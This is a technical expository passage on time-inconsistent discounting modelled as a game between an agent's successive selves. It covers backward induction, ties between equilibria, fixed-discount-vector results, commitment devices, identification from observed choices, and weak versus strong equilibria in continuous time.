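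The game may also need fewer players than time-steps. Two neighbouring selves can be merged into one player if their discount vectors are multiples of each other on the steps that both still face. By the one-deviation property, merging them leaves the subgame-perfect policies unchanged. For example, if someone discounts geometrically with one factor in childhood, another in working life and a third in retirement, the selves within each period agree, so three players are enough however many steps the model has.

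### Backward induction in general

Ekeland and Lazrak write that the best a decision-maker can do is guess what her successors plan and choose accordingly. In a finite game, she can calculate their plans by backward induction. The calculation must track, for each self j, the value W(j, h) to that self of the rewards still to come after history h, assuming that all the selves yet to move follow the policy already found. Let r(h,a) be the reward from taking action a at history h, p(o | h,a) the probability of observation o, and hao the resulting history.

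1. Set W(j, h) = 0 for every self j and every history h that contains all T steps.
2. Start with k = T. At every history h where self k moves, find an action a that maximises d(k,k) · r(h,a) + Σ p(o | h,a) · W(k, hao), summed over all observations o, and make it self k's choice.
3. Using that action, calculate W(j, h) = d(j,k) · r(h,a) + Σ p(o | h,a) · W(j, hao) for every self j up to and including k.
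4. Reduce k by 1 and return to step 2, until self 1 has chosen.

Only self k maximises at time-step k. Earlier selves value its action by their own weights but cannot change it. Each self has finitely many actions, so it always has a best one, and the procedure always produces a policy. No self can gain by changing its own action at any history, so the policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter derive this from a variant of Kuhn's theorem on finite games.

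The sums over observations account for chance. Suppose that if self 1 continues, the 3 at step 2 is unavailable with probability q, in which case self 2 has to wait. Self 2 observes whether the 3 is available before it moves. Self 1 now values continuing at 9q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 4q, so it continues if q is greater than three-quarters and stops if q is smaller.

### Why one value function is not enough

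For a single agent that discounts geometrically, a program needs to store only one value for each history or state, because the value of the future seen from one step earlier is γ times its value now. One value is also enough for any time-consistent matrix, because W(k, h) is then α(k) times W(1, h).

With an inconsistent matrix, this shortcut can give the wrong answer. In the three-step example, the future after continuing is worth 9 to self 2. If a program used this 9 in self 1's calculation, it would value continuing at 2 + 9 = 11 and choose it over stopping, which is worth 8. But self 1 gives the 3 at step 2 a weight of only 1, so for self 1 the future is worth 3 and continuing is worth 2 + 3 = 5.

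The procedure therefore calculates k values at each history where self k moves. In a Markov decision process, this comes to 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 values for each state. With 100 steps, that is 5,050 values per state, compared with 100 for a single agent with a consistent matrix. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the work.

Gan and colleagues do the same calculation one self at a time, starting with the last. For each self t, their algorithm uses that self's discount factor to evaluate the later selves' policy from the end back to step t, then chooses self t's action. This takes on the order of T² · |S| iterations, where |S| is the number of states. The method also covers some games with no last step, because they start from a step after which all selves use the same policy.

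The published listing of the algorithm has two errors that need correcting before it is programmed. First, it evaluates all later steps using the actions of self t + 1, but under the paper's definition of value, step i should use the actions of self i. Second, the line that chooses self t's action also refers to the actions of self t + 1, when it should compare all the actions available to self t.

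The method also works for objectives other than the average of summed rewards. *Time-inconsistent Risk-sensitive Equilibrium for Countable-stated Markov Decision Processes* (2019) applies it to costs and to risk-sensitive decision-makers. The last self solves an ordinary control problem. The self before it recalculates the cost of that solution using its own discounting, then makes its own choice.

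The selves cannot share a value function, but they can share a forecast of rewards. A program can store the expected reward sequence that follows each state and let every self apply its own weights to it. This still takes on the order of T² numbers per state, because each sequence contains a number for every remaining step. However, a modeller can see the agent's expected rewards and value them for any self without running the procedure again.

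Quasi-hyperbolic discounting saves more work, because everything after the present has the weights βδ, βδ² and so on, so any two earlier selves value the rewards from a later step onwards in the same proportions. Let C(h) be the expected sum of the rewards after history h, weighted by 1, δ, δ² and so on. At each history, self k chooses the action a that maximises r(h,a) + βδ · Σ p(o | h,a) · C(hao). The program then sets C(h) to r(h,a) + δ · Σ p(o | h,a) · C(hao), where a is the action self k chose. The second formula omits β because earlier selves do not apply it between step k and step k + 1. The program needs only one value per history, and in a Markov decision process the work grows only in proportion to the horizon.

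### An action that neither discount factor would choose alone

The equilibrium is not always a compromise between what the selves would do if each controlled the whole future. In an example from Gan and colleagues, self 0 discounts with a factor of 0.1 and all later selves with a factor of 0.8. From the starting state, the agent can stay where it is, move to a second state, or collect a reward of 4 and move to a third state that gives a reward of 3 at every later step.

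An agent that always used the discount factor 0.1 would stay in the starting state forever, while one that always used 0.8 would move to the second state, even though the move itself gives no reward. All the selves from step 1 onwards use 0.8, so they behave like the second agent, and their policy solves an ordinary problem with a constant discount factor.

Self 0 would like to stay if later selves also stayed. But if self 0 stays, self 1 would move to the second state, and self 0 would get nothing at the next step. So self 0 goes to the third state, which it values at 4 + 3 × (0.1 + 0.1² + …) ≈ 4.33. A modeller who solved the problem separately for each discount factor would not find this action in either solution.

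### Ties

A single agent with one discount vector can break ties however it likes without changing the value it gets. In a game between selves, how one self breaks a tie may matter a lot to an earlier self. If self 2's weight on step 3 in the three-step example is 2 instead of 1, taking the 3 and waiting are both worth 9 to self 2. Self 1 then stops and gets 8 if self 2 would take the 3, but continues and gets 9 if self 2 would wait.

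Both policies are subgame-perfect equilibria. Self 2 is indifferent when it chooses, but the way it breaks the tie also affects its own payoff. If self 1 expects self 2 to take the 3, self 1 stops, and self 2 gets nothing in the remaining steps. If self 1 expects self 2 to wait, self 2 gets 9.

Backward induction does not determine which of these equilibria the selves will play. Gan and colleagues' algorithm picks arbitrarily among the best actions, so the result may depend on the order in which a program lists them. Small errors in the weights can also change the result. With a weight of 1.999 on step 3, self 2 prefers the 3, and with a weight of 2.001 it prefers to wait, so the value to self 1 jumps from 8 to 9. A modeller should state how the program breaks ties and test whether the result changes under another rule. Finding every equilibrium means following each tied action separately,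 and ten unrelated ties between two actions produce 1,024 policies.

Self 2 could also randomise when it is indifferent. If it waits with probability p, self 1 values continuing at 5 + 4p and is willing to continue if p is at least three-quarters. Randomising is never necessary in a finite game of this kind, because each self has a best action it can take with certainty.

An indifferent self can even make its choice depend on the past. Suppose self 1 has a second way to continue, which pays 1.2 instead of 1 and leads to the same state. Self 2 could wait after the 1 but take the 3 after the 1.2. Self 1 would then value continuing with the 1 at 9 and continuing with the 1.2 at 5.4, so it would give up the extra 0.2. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium because self 2 loses nothing by either choice. A table with one action for each state and step cannot represent it, so a modeller using such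 tables may miss equilibria when there are ties.

According to Lattimore and Hutter, ties are harmless if, whenever one self is indifferent between two policies, every self is. Each self then values all the resulting equilibria equally. Their general setting does not guarantee this condition, and they see the difficulty of choosing between equilibria as another reason to prefer time-consistent matrices. In a finite game where no self faces a tie at any history, backward induction produces a single policy, which is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

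## Whether one fixed discount schedule could do the same

Backward induction produces one policy for the whole agent, but there is not always a fixed discount vector that would lead an ordinary agent to choose the same policy. Lattimore and Hutter construct an example to show this. A fixed vector gives each date one weight, which every self uses. The agent is then time-consistent, and by the condition proved earlier, every time-consistent agent can be described this way. If a fixed vector that gave the same policy always existed, a modeller could look for it and drop the game.

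### A policy that no fixed vector explains

In the example, nothing happens at step 1. The agent then enters one of two branches with equal probability, whatever it has done. Each branch is a version of the three-step example moved one step later, so self 2 chooses whether to stop and self 3 chooses whether to wait. Self 3 can take an immediate reward of 3 in the "rich" branch, as in the three-step example, but only 1 in the "poor" branch. Self 2 has the discount vector (\*, 2, 1, 2) and self 3 has (\*, \*, 3, 1).

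| Branch | Course of play | Rewards at steps 2, 3, 4 | Value to self 2 | Value to self 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Both | Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Rich | Continue, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Poor | Continue, then take the 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the rich branch, self 2 stops because self 3 would take the 3, as in the earlier example. In the poor branch, self 3 would rather wait, so self 2 continues and gets 9.

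The branches differ only in a reward that the agent never collects in either. To make the same choices, an agent with one fixed discount vector would have to prefer the rewards 4, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 3 in the rich branch and the reverse in the poor branch, which no vector allows.

Cutting a reward that lies beyond "continue" makes continuing more attractive to self 2 because it removes self 3's temptation, whereas the same cut can only make continuing less attractive to a single agent with one fixed discount schedule.

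Lattimore and Hutter also claim too much when they say that any search for the highest expected discounted reward would behave the same in both branches, whatever the discounting. An agent with weights of 1, 2 and 0 on steps 2, 3 and 4 values taking the 3 at 7 and stopping at 4, so it continues in the rich branch. In the poor branch it gets only 3 by continuing, so it stops. But a single agent cannot strictly prefer both to stop in the rich branch and to continue in the poor one.

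### Ties in the published proof

The published proof treats both of these preferences as strict. But a policy is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, so an indifferent agent could also follow the equilibrium policy.

One such agent has weights of 1, 1 and 2/3 on steps 2, 3 and 4. In the rich branch, all three courses of play are worth 4. In the poor branch, stopping and waiting are both worth 4, and taking the 1 is worth 2. The equilibrium policy is therefore one of this agent's optimal policies.

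If we also require the policy to be optimal at the history where self 3 would take the 3, this is the only vector that works, apart from its multiples and the zero vector. Call the weights a, b and c. The agent must be indifferent between stopping and waiting, so 3a = b + 3c. In the rich branch, taking the 3 must be at least as good as waiting, so 2b ≥ 3c, and stopping must be at least as good as taking the 3, so a ≥ b. The first two conditions imply a ≤ b, which together with the third gives a = b and therefore c = 2a/3.

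The published example therefore shows only that no fixed vector makes the equilibrium policy the *unique* best policy. A small change to the environment repairs the proof. Raise the reward for stopping in the poor branch from 4 to 4.2. Self 2 still continues there, because stopping is now worth 8.4 to it and continuing is worth 9. A fixed vector would have to satisfy

- 3a ≥ b + 3c, to stop in the rich branch
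- b + 3c ≥ 3.2a, to continue in the poor branch.

These imply that a is zero, and then b and c are zero too. An agent with no weight on any of these steps is indifferent between all policies, so it explains nothing. The theorem has to exclude this case anyway, and it holds once the case is excluded. Any stopping reward between 4 and 4.5 would work, and dividing all the rewards by 4.2 brings them into the range from 0 to 1.

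The repaired example also rules out agents that do not add up weighted rewards. Suppose an agent can rank whole sequences of rewards in any way, as long as it prefers a larger reward to a smaller one. To follow the equilibrium policy, it would have to rank 4, 0, 0 at least as high as 1, 1, 3, and 1, 1, 3 at least as high as 4.2, 0, 0. It would then have to rank 4, 0, 0 at least as high as 4.2, 0, 0, which contradicts its preference for larger rewards.

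However, the argument takes the rewards as given. A modeller who may invent new rewards can make any policy optimal by assigning a reward of 1 to each action the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action. This matters when the modeller has to infer the rewards from behaviour.

### A cake that hides the conflict

By the theorem, a fixed vector sometimes fails, but one succeeds in some well-known problems. Suppose a person divides a cake over three periods, gets satisfaction log c from eating an amount c, and discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Self 1 then has weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and self 2 has weights of 1 and 1/2 on the two remaining periods.

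With log utility, a person who can choose the whole division gives each period a share proportional to its weight. Self 1 wants to divide the cake into 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The naive self 1 eats half, expecting self 2 to split the rest equally. Self 2 instead eats two-thirds of the remaining half, so the actual shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

The sophisticated self 1 knows that self 2 will eat two-thirds of the remainder. If self 1 eats c, its value is

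log c + ½ log(⅔(1 − c)) + ½ log(⅓(1 − c)) = log c + log(1 − c) + a constant.

This is largest at c = 1/2, so the sophisticated shares are also 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Self 2's behaviour affects only the constant. Self 1 dislikes how self 2 will divide the remainder, but cannot change the proportions by eating more or less.

A consistent person with weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 on the three periods would choose the same shares. Selden and Wei derive these weights for general β and δ. The weights work at any prices and for a cake of any size, because with log utility the person always spends the same fraction of their wealth on each period. They fall by a third between the first two periods and by a half between the last two, so they are neither geometric nor quasi-hyperbolic.

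The vector depends on the problem as well as the person. With four periods instead of three, the same β and δ require weights of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the weights on the second and third periods change although the person's selves discount as before. The vector also fails if we change the kind of choice. Suppose self 1 values rewards directly instead of by their logarithm, and can have a reward of 0.6 now or a reward of 1 in the next period. Self 1 takes the 0.6, because it values the later reward at 0.5. A person with fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 waits, because they value the later reward at 2/3.

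Selden and Wei give two kinds of general condition for such cases. Under the first, the utilities have a form that makes first-period spending independent of later prices, as in the log example. Under the second, last-period consumption enters each self's utility linearly. The fixed utility function then takes its first-period term from self 1 and its second-period term from self 2. Neither condition requires the selves to agree, although a 1973 theorem by Blackorby and colleagues had seemed to imply that they must. Selden and Wei conjecture that a fixed utility exists exactly when the naive and sophisticated choices coincide, but they have not proved it.

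### Strotz's shortcut and Pollak's correction

Strotz thought he had found a fixed schedule that would work much more widely. According to his 1955 paper, a person who cannot bind their future self should replace their true discount function with an exponential one that always falls at the true function's present rate. The rest of the true function would not matter.

In his derivation, the person controls consumption for a short interval and chooses how best to spread it over that interval. Under the best plan, marginal utility rises at the same rate as the discount function falls. As the interval shrinks to zero, this rate approaches the discount rate at the present moment. Every self has the same discount rate at its own present moment, so the resulting plan looks like an exponential discounter's.

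But the derivation fixes in advance the total consumed during the interval. This removes the decision the selves disagree about, which is how much to consume now and how much to leave for later. In a footnote, Strotz mentions another version of the problem, in which the person chooses consumption for one period at a time. This version is the game between selves. It seemed to him "more complex and less fruitful in its implications", and he had not finished working on it.

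Robert Pollak corrected Strotz's result in 1968. As Encarnacion explains in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, Pollak let the person reconsider at a fixed set of dates and solved the problem by backward induction. He then moved the dates closer and closer together. With log utility, the limit is the path a naive person would follow. Strotz's exponential schedule gives a different path, so it cannot be the sophisticated solution.

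The difference can be large. Suppose a person has a stock to last ten years and gives consumption s years ahead a weight of 1/(1 + s). With log utility, the person starts by consuming at a rate of 1/log 11, or about 42 per cent of the stock per year, whether naive or sophisticated. The discount function initially falls at 100 per cent per year. Strotz's schedule applies that initial rate to the whole future, so the person starts by consuming at about 100 per cent of the stock per year. In the three-period cake, Strotz's schedule would give weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the person would eat 4/7 in the first period instead of 1/2.

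Encarnacion reports that Strotz apparently accepted the criticism. In *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, Tyson (2007) credits the correction with starting a long and productive debate about strategic equilibrium in games between selves.

Encarnacion objected that Pollak's solution restricts what later selves can do and so relies on a kind of precommitment. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because the restrictions are predictions of what later selves will freely choose. He also proposed a different exponential schedule, one that gives the present the same weight relative to the whole period as the true discount function does. In the ten-year example, its rate is about 41 per cent per year. The person starts by consuming at the correct 42 per cent, but after five years would have to consume 47 per cent of the remaining stock per year to follow the schedule, while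 the self at that date prefers 56 per cent. The schedule therefore works only if the person actually adopts the new discount function, and then there is no conflict to solve.

### When foresight increases saving

Pollak's result holds for log utility with any discount weights. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, study the more general power utility c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where a larger θ means a stronger preference for smooth consumption over time and θ = 1 is the log case. In their model, the person has a finite life, and each self may have any positive discount weights.

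They prove that the sophisticated person saves a larger fraction of wealth than the naive one if θ is above 1, and a smaller fraction if θ is below 1. The fractions are equal in the last two periods, and in every period if the selves do not disagree. The result holds whether the person gives too much weight to the present or to the future, so present-biased people who understand their bias save more than those who don't only if θ is above 1.

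For the cake with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the shares eaten in the first period are:

| θ | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 69.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 41.1% |

Groneck and colleagues prove the result by working backwards through the person's life, but there is a shorter way to see it. In this model, each later self consumes a fixed fraction of whatever wealth it receives. If self k saves an amount S, later selves therefore consume fixed shares s(t) of it, and self k values its savings at

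B · S^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where B = Σ d(k,t) · s(t)^(1−θ), summed over all later steps t.

The naive self expects the shares it would choose itself, which give its savings the highest possible value. The sophisticated self expects the actual shares, which give its savings a lower value. If θ is below 1, a lower value means a smaller B, so an extra unit of saving is worth less and the sophisticated self saves less than the naive one. If θ is above 1, the factor 1/(1 − θ) is negative, so a lower value means a larger B. An extra unit of saving is then worth more, and the sophisticated self saves more to make up for the bad division. These results hold whichever direction the bias takes, because any departure from self k's preferred shares lowers the value of its savings.

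The size of the effect depends on θ. Groneck and colleagues use a range of 0.5 to 2, taken from the literature. In their calibrated model of a whole life, with θ = 2, the difference in consumption between the two types runs from −0.8 per cent in the first year to 1.4 per cent in the last. With θ = 0.5, the differences are much larger.

The result still holds if investments are risky and the person chooses a portfolio, because consumption remains a fixed fraction of wealth. It can fail if labour income is risky or the person cannot borrow freely. The fraction self 2 consumes may then depend on how much wealth it receives, so a sophisticated self 1 can influence that fraction by saving more or less. Even the log result fails in a three-period model with income risk in the last period, although Salanié and Treich claimed in 2006 that it would hold. It holds if only the middle period's income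 is risky.

Outside the log case, a fixed set of discount weights may fit the sophisticated person's choices at one interest rate but not at another. With θ = 0.5 and no interest, weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 reproduce how the sophisticated person divides the cake. If savings grow by 44 per cent per period, the second weight has to be about 0.63. Selden and Wei show that for quasi-hyperbolic discounting with power utility other than the log, no fixed utility function reproduces the choices at all prices.

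### What choices can reveal about the selves

So far the rewards have been known, but someone who studies real choices usually has to infer both the rewards and the discounting. In Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a sophisticated agent with quasi-hyperbolic discounting repeatedly chooses from a short list of options. The analyst sees the agent's state and how often it chooses each option there, but not the random shocks that also affect its choices.

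With standard assumptions about the shocks, the logarithm of the odds of choosing option j over a reference option is

u(j) + βδ × (expected future value after j − expected future value after the reference option).

Here u(j) is the immediate utility of option j in that state, and the reference option has an immediate utility of zero. The last period has no future term, so the log odds equal u(j). For any β and δ, the analyst can then work back one period at a time, calculating the future term and subtracting it from the log odds to get u(j).

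Every pair of β and δ therefore fits the data perfectly, each with its own utilities. This includes pairs with β = 1, which describe an ordinary geometric discounter. So without restrictions on the utilities, we cannot conclude from the data that the agent's selves disagree. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which keeps the rewards fixed.

Abbring and colleagues assume that an option has the same immediate utility in two states with different future consequences. For example, an announcement of next month's prices might affect the value of waiting but not the pleasure of using a product today. If the agent chooses differently in the two states, the difference must come from how it values the future.

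Each such restriction gives one polynomial equation in β and δ. With T periods and restrictions at periods t and t′, at most (T − t)(T − t′) pairs of values solve both equations, unless the two polynomials have a common factor. For example, with ten periods and restrictions at periods 2 and 3, there can be up to 56 pairs. If no pair solves both equations, the model is inconsistent with the data.

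Even when β and δ have a unique solution, they are hard to estimate separately. In simulations of a three-period model, Abbring and colleagues can estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ individually. The difficulty arises in the cake example because a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 and a geometric discounter with a discount factor of 0.5 both eat two-thirds of what is left when two periods remain. Their choices differ only when three periods remain, when the first eats 50 per cent and the second 57 per cent. Abbring and colleagues say the same difficulty arises in an application to margarine purchases, but the version of the paper posted in 2025 omits those results because the data were no longer accessible.

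The analyst must also know whether the agent is naive or sophisticated. The method of Abbring and colleagues assumes a sophisticated agent and does not readily extend to partly naive ones. In the investment model of *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024), a sophisticated investor can be regarded as a naive one with a different β. An analyst who assumed the wrong type could therefore fit the investor's choices and still get β wrong.

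Inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, faces a further problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that if all rewards are zero, every policy is precommitted, naive and sophisticated at once. Observed behaviour alone therefore never rules out all-zero rewards.

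Selden and Wei point out that data on consumption and prices cannot in general distinguish a person whose selves disagree from a consistent person with the corresponding fixed utility. Data on the person's investments sometimes can. Suppose the person provides for the second and third periods by buying bonds that mature in each, and buys only what they expect to need. In the cake example, with no interest, the naive self 1 buys bonds worth 1/4 for each period, and self 2 then sells a third of the longer ones to eat more. The consistent person with weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 buys bonds worth 1/3 and 1/6 and never sells any. The sophisticated person does exactly the same as the consistent one, so the bond data can identify only the naive person.

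A sophisticated person would reveal the conflict by giving something up to restrict their later choices. In the cake example, self 1 would give up about 3 per cent of the cake to make self 2 divide the remainder equally, while the consistent person would give up nothing. Abbring and colleagues suggest basing identification on such choices, which to their knowledge nobody had yet done formally for this kind of model. Lattimore and Hutter's rich branch offers a similar test, because self 2 would give up some reward to have self 3's immediate reward cut from 3 to 1, and no agent with a single fixed discount vector would do that.

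## What the game assumes about commitment

In the game between selves, a self can bind or influence later selves only by using the actions its environment offers to change the situation they will face, for example by spending money they would otherwise have had. A promise or plan has no effect unless the later self would want to keep it anyway.

Strotz compared the agent to a family of brothers with an estate. The oldest brother divides the income each year, then dies, and the next brother takes over. Each brother cares about all of them, but not equally, so the head of the family knows that his successors will divide the income differently. He can set up an irrevocable trust or be extra generous to his favourites while he is still in charge.

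The trust is an example of what Strotz called *precommitment*, in which a person removes a future option or arranges a penalty for taking it. The extra generosity is an example of *consistent planning*, in which the person accepts that later selves will choose for themselves and does the best they can given that. The sophisticated policy is consistent planning, and it includes precommitment only where some action in the environment makes it possible.

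### A commitment device as an action

Strotz gave everyday examples of precommitment. People joined Christmas clubs, savings plans with low returns, and he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although taking it sooner would have earned him interest. A modeller represents such a *commitment device* as an extra action available to an earlier self, with its own cost and consequences.

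In the three-step example, self 1 stops because self 2 would take the 3 instead of waiting. Give self 1 a third action, "bind", which works like continuing but costs c units of the first reward and forces self 2 to wait. The rewards are then 1 − c, 1 and 3, and self 1 values them at

2(1 − c) + 1 + 2×3 = 9 − 2c.

Stopping is worth 8, so self 1 binds self 2 if c is less than 0.5. In Lattimore and Hutter's framework, the agent has the same set of actions at every step, so the modeller cannot delete one of self 2's actions. The modeller can represent binding with an environment that gives the same rewards whatever self 2 does after self 1 has bound it.

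Binding also benefits self 2, even though it removes the option self 2 would have chosen, because self 1 would otherwise stop and leave self 2 with nothing.

A penalty can work as well as a prohibition. If self 2 loses f units of reward at step 2 for taking the 3, it values taking it at 9 − 3f and waiting at 6, so it waits if f is more than 1. If the penalty arrives at step 3 instead, it has to be more than 3, because self 2 gives that step only a third of the weight. In either case self 2 waits, so it never incurs the penalty. The same calculation applies to a bond that self 2 can escape by giving up reward. If escaping takes less than one unit at step 2, self 1 gains nothing from the bond. Odysseus, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, foresaw this problem and told them to resist his attempts to get free.

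Other devices change who makes the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a retirement plan that deducts contributions from a worker's pay, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. The notice period lets last month's self, who is not yet immediately tempted to spend the money, control this month's contribution. If self 2 could take the 3 only when self 1 had given notice, self 1 would not give it, and no penalty would be necessary.

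A commitment device serves whichever self uses it, which may not be the most far-sighted one. Strotz counted borrowing as precommitment because a debt forces later selves to pay for present consumption. Self 2's temptation in the three-step example has the same structure, since taking the 3 gains it 2 units at step 2 and leaves self 3 with nothing instead of 3. A model that includes devices for saving but not for borrowing will make the agent look more prudent than the environment allows.

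The precommitted policy is the outcome of a game in which the first self has a free device that can enforce any plan. The first self chooses the plan it considers best, and every later self has to follow it. The sophisticated policy is the outcome of the game without this device, so comparing the two policies compares two environments. A naive agent would not pay for a commitment device, because it expects its later selves to follow the plan anyway.

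### Why people rarely bind themselves

Strotz was puzzled that people do not precommit more often. His explanation was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will give something up to keep options that a binding commitment would remove.

The three-step example shows how quickly uncertainty reduces the value of binding. Suppose that with probability q the reward of 3 at step 3 will not arrive, and that self 2 learns this before it moves. If self 2 is bound, it has to wait anyway, and the rewards are then 1 − c, 1 and 0. Self 1 values binding at 9 − 2c − 6q on average. With q = 0.1 it will give up at most 0.2 for the device instead of 0.5, and if q is a sixth or more it would not accept the device even at c = 0.

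A bond is worth more if it lets self 2 take the 3 when the later reward fails. With this exemption, binding is worth 9 − 2c − 4q, and with q = 0.1 self 1 will pay up to 0.3. But somebody has to verify that the later reward has failed, because self 2 would like to claim the exemption either way.

Changes in taste enter the model in a similar way. If the agent may stop enjoying something, its reward from that thing is uncertain, and the modeller should include this uncertainty in the environment. A modeller who leaves it out will overestimate how much the agent would give up to bind itself.

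### The length of a step

A self controls everything within its own step, so the modeller's choice of step length is also an assumption about how long the agent can commit. In Dimitri and van Eijck's example, an employer reviews a contract only once a year, so the model needs one self per year rather than one per month.

The effect appears when a person divides a cake over four periods, with log utility and quasi-hyperbolic weights of β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In the table, each self's weights stay the same and only the number of periods a self controls changes.

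| Periods each self controls | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Two | 40% | 20% | 27% | 13% |
| All four | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With one period per self, the second self eats half of what it receives. With two periods per self, the first self also decides how much to eat in period 2, and saves more for later. By the first self's own weights, this extra control is worth as much as about 3.5 per cent more cake, and control over all four periods is worth as much as about 6 per cent more. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, changing the step length can also change the preferences, because β applies to every step except the present one. A modeller who moves from days to weeks has to decide whether the whole week counts as the present.

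Strotz noticed this issue in the footnote where he set aside the game with one choice per period. He preferred a version in which the person chooses every second period and divides an amount between that period and the next. Only this version matched his continuous model, because he thought of all deliberate action as "precommitments over successive intervals" and then made the intervals shorter and shorter.

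The game also makes an assumption about commitment by defining a strategy as either a list of amounts or a rule. Control theorists call a fixed list of actions an *open-loop* strategy and a rule that responds to the current state a *closed-loop* strategy. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2022), a survey of games between selves in continuous time, applies the distinction to Strotz's problem. If later selves will eat fixed amounts whatever happens, and the whole stock has to be used, the present self has no choice but to eat what remains after subtracting those amounts. Every division of the stock is therefore an equilibrium. If later selves instead eat fractions of whatever they receive, the present self can eat more and leave them less. The policies defined at the beginning give an action for every history, so they are closed-loop strategies and don't make every division an equilibrium in this way.

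### Steps that shrink to nothing

In continuous time, a self that controls only one instant can change the rate of consumption at that instant, but this does not change how much the person has left or the value of the plan. Every policy would therefore satisfy the equilibrium condition used for discrete steps.

Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, solved this by letting the self at time t bind its immediate successors for a short interval of length ε, and then letting ε shrink to zero. They borrowed the idea from Robert Aumann's model of a market with a continuum of traders, in which one trader has no influence on prices but a small group has a little. If the self consumes at a rate c during the interval and all later selves follow the strategy σ, its total value is approximately

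P₀ + ε · P₁(c).

P₀ does not depend on c, so the self chooses c to maximise P₁. The strategy σ is an equilibrium if it prescribes this choice at every time and for every stock. For a person using up a stock, the best c makes the marginal utility of consuming now equal to the marginal value of saving. The present self uses its own weights to value what later selves will choose to do with the savings.

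If later selves consume fixed fractions of their wealth, one per cent more savings raises all later consumption by one per cent. With log utility, the present self therefore consumes at a rate equal to its stock divided by the sum of its weights over the remaining time. Pollak found the same path by shortening the periods.

### A gain too small for the definition

Most later work in continuous time uses a condition of this kind. Let G(ε) be what the present self gains by departing from the strategy for a time ε. The condition requires that G(ε)/ε tend to zero or to a negative number as ε shrinks to zero. A strategy can meet this condition even if the self gains from every departure, as when G(ε) = ε².

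Huang and Zhou (2018), in *Strong and Weak Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, call a strategy that meets this condition a *weak* equilibrium. In a *strong* equilibrium, departing to any given alternative brings no gain if the departure is brief enough. They construct an example with two states, in which the agent controls the rate at which it leaves each state and its discount function is a mixture of two exponentials. In one weak equilibrium, the agent leaves the second state at a rate of 7/12. Any lower rate is equally good to first order, but a brief switch to a lower rate is slightly better to second order. Each self gains very little by switching, but every self in that state has the same incentive, so actual behaviour could move far from the calculated policy.

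As the steps of a discrete model shorten, its equilibria can converge to a policy from which the agent would still gain by briefly departing. Huang and Zhou prove that when discrete-time equilibria converge in their setting, the limit is a weak equilibrium, and they give an example where it is not strong. The agent in that example is in a bad state and never tries to leave. In continuous time, a brief effort to leave would raise the agent's payoff by a second-order amount. In discrete time, an escape takes effect only at the next step, and this small delay makes the effort not worthwhile, so never trying to leave is an exact equilibrium for every sufficiently short step. The limit is strong if the immediate payoff is strictly concave in the agent's control.

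A strong equilibrium does not always exist. According to He and Zhou, He and Jiang showed that there is none in three well-known portfolio and consumption problems, and proposed an intermediate concept, the *regular* equilibrium, which exists in all three. Possamaï and Rossato (2025), in *Variance strikes back*, still describe the weak version as the most widely adopted. *Closed-loop strong equilibria for time-inconsistent control problems with higher-order moments* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for an equilibrium to be strong when the agent cares about higher moments of the outcome as well as its mean and variance.

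All these definitions test only brief departures. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, consider this unavoidable in continuous time. A modeller can often avoid the difficulty by using discrete steps, each lasting for the time the agent can actually commit to a decision. The equilibrium condition is then exact. If a continuous model is more convenient, the modeller should check the second-order gain wherever two actions tie to first order.

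### Keeping a plan without a bond

In the game described so far, only the environment can bind a later self. Several philosophers object that people can also simply do what they decided to do. McClennen calls this resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), and David Gauthier and Michael Bratman have defended related views.

McClennen argues against an assumption called *separability*, which says that at each point of choice, a rational agent decides as if its life began there. Earlier choices matter only as facts about the situation. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, quotes his complaint that under separability a decision made at time t "has no force at time t+1" unless the agent would independently make it again. The same is true in the game between selves, because each self considers only the rewards still to come.

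The objection looks powerful in the three-step example, because both selves would gain if self 2 were resolute and self 1 could count on it. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that an agent should judge its way of deliberating by the results, rather than judge each act separately. An agent that sometimes keeps to a plan against its current preference does better, by the standards of all the selves involved, than one that never does. Bratman adds that a planner should consider how things will look at the end of the plan. By step 3, the agent has either a reward of 3 or nothing, and it will regret having nothing.

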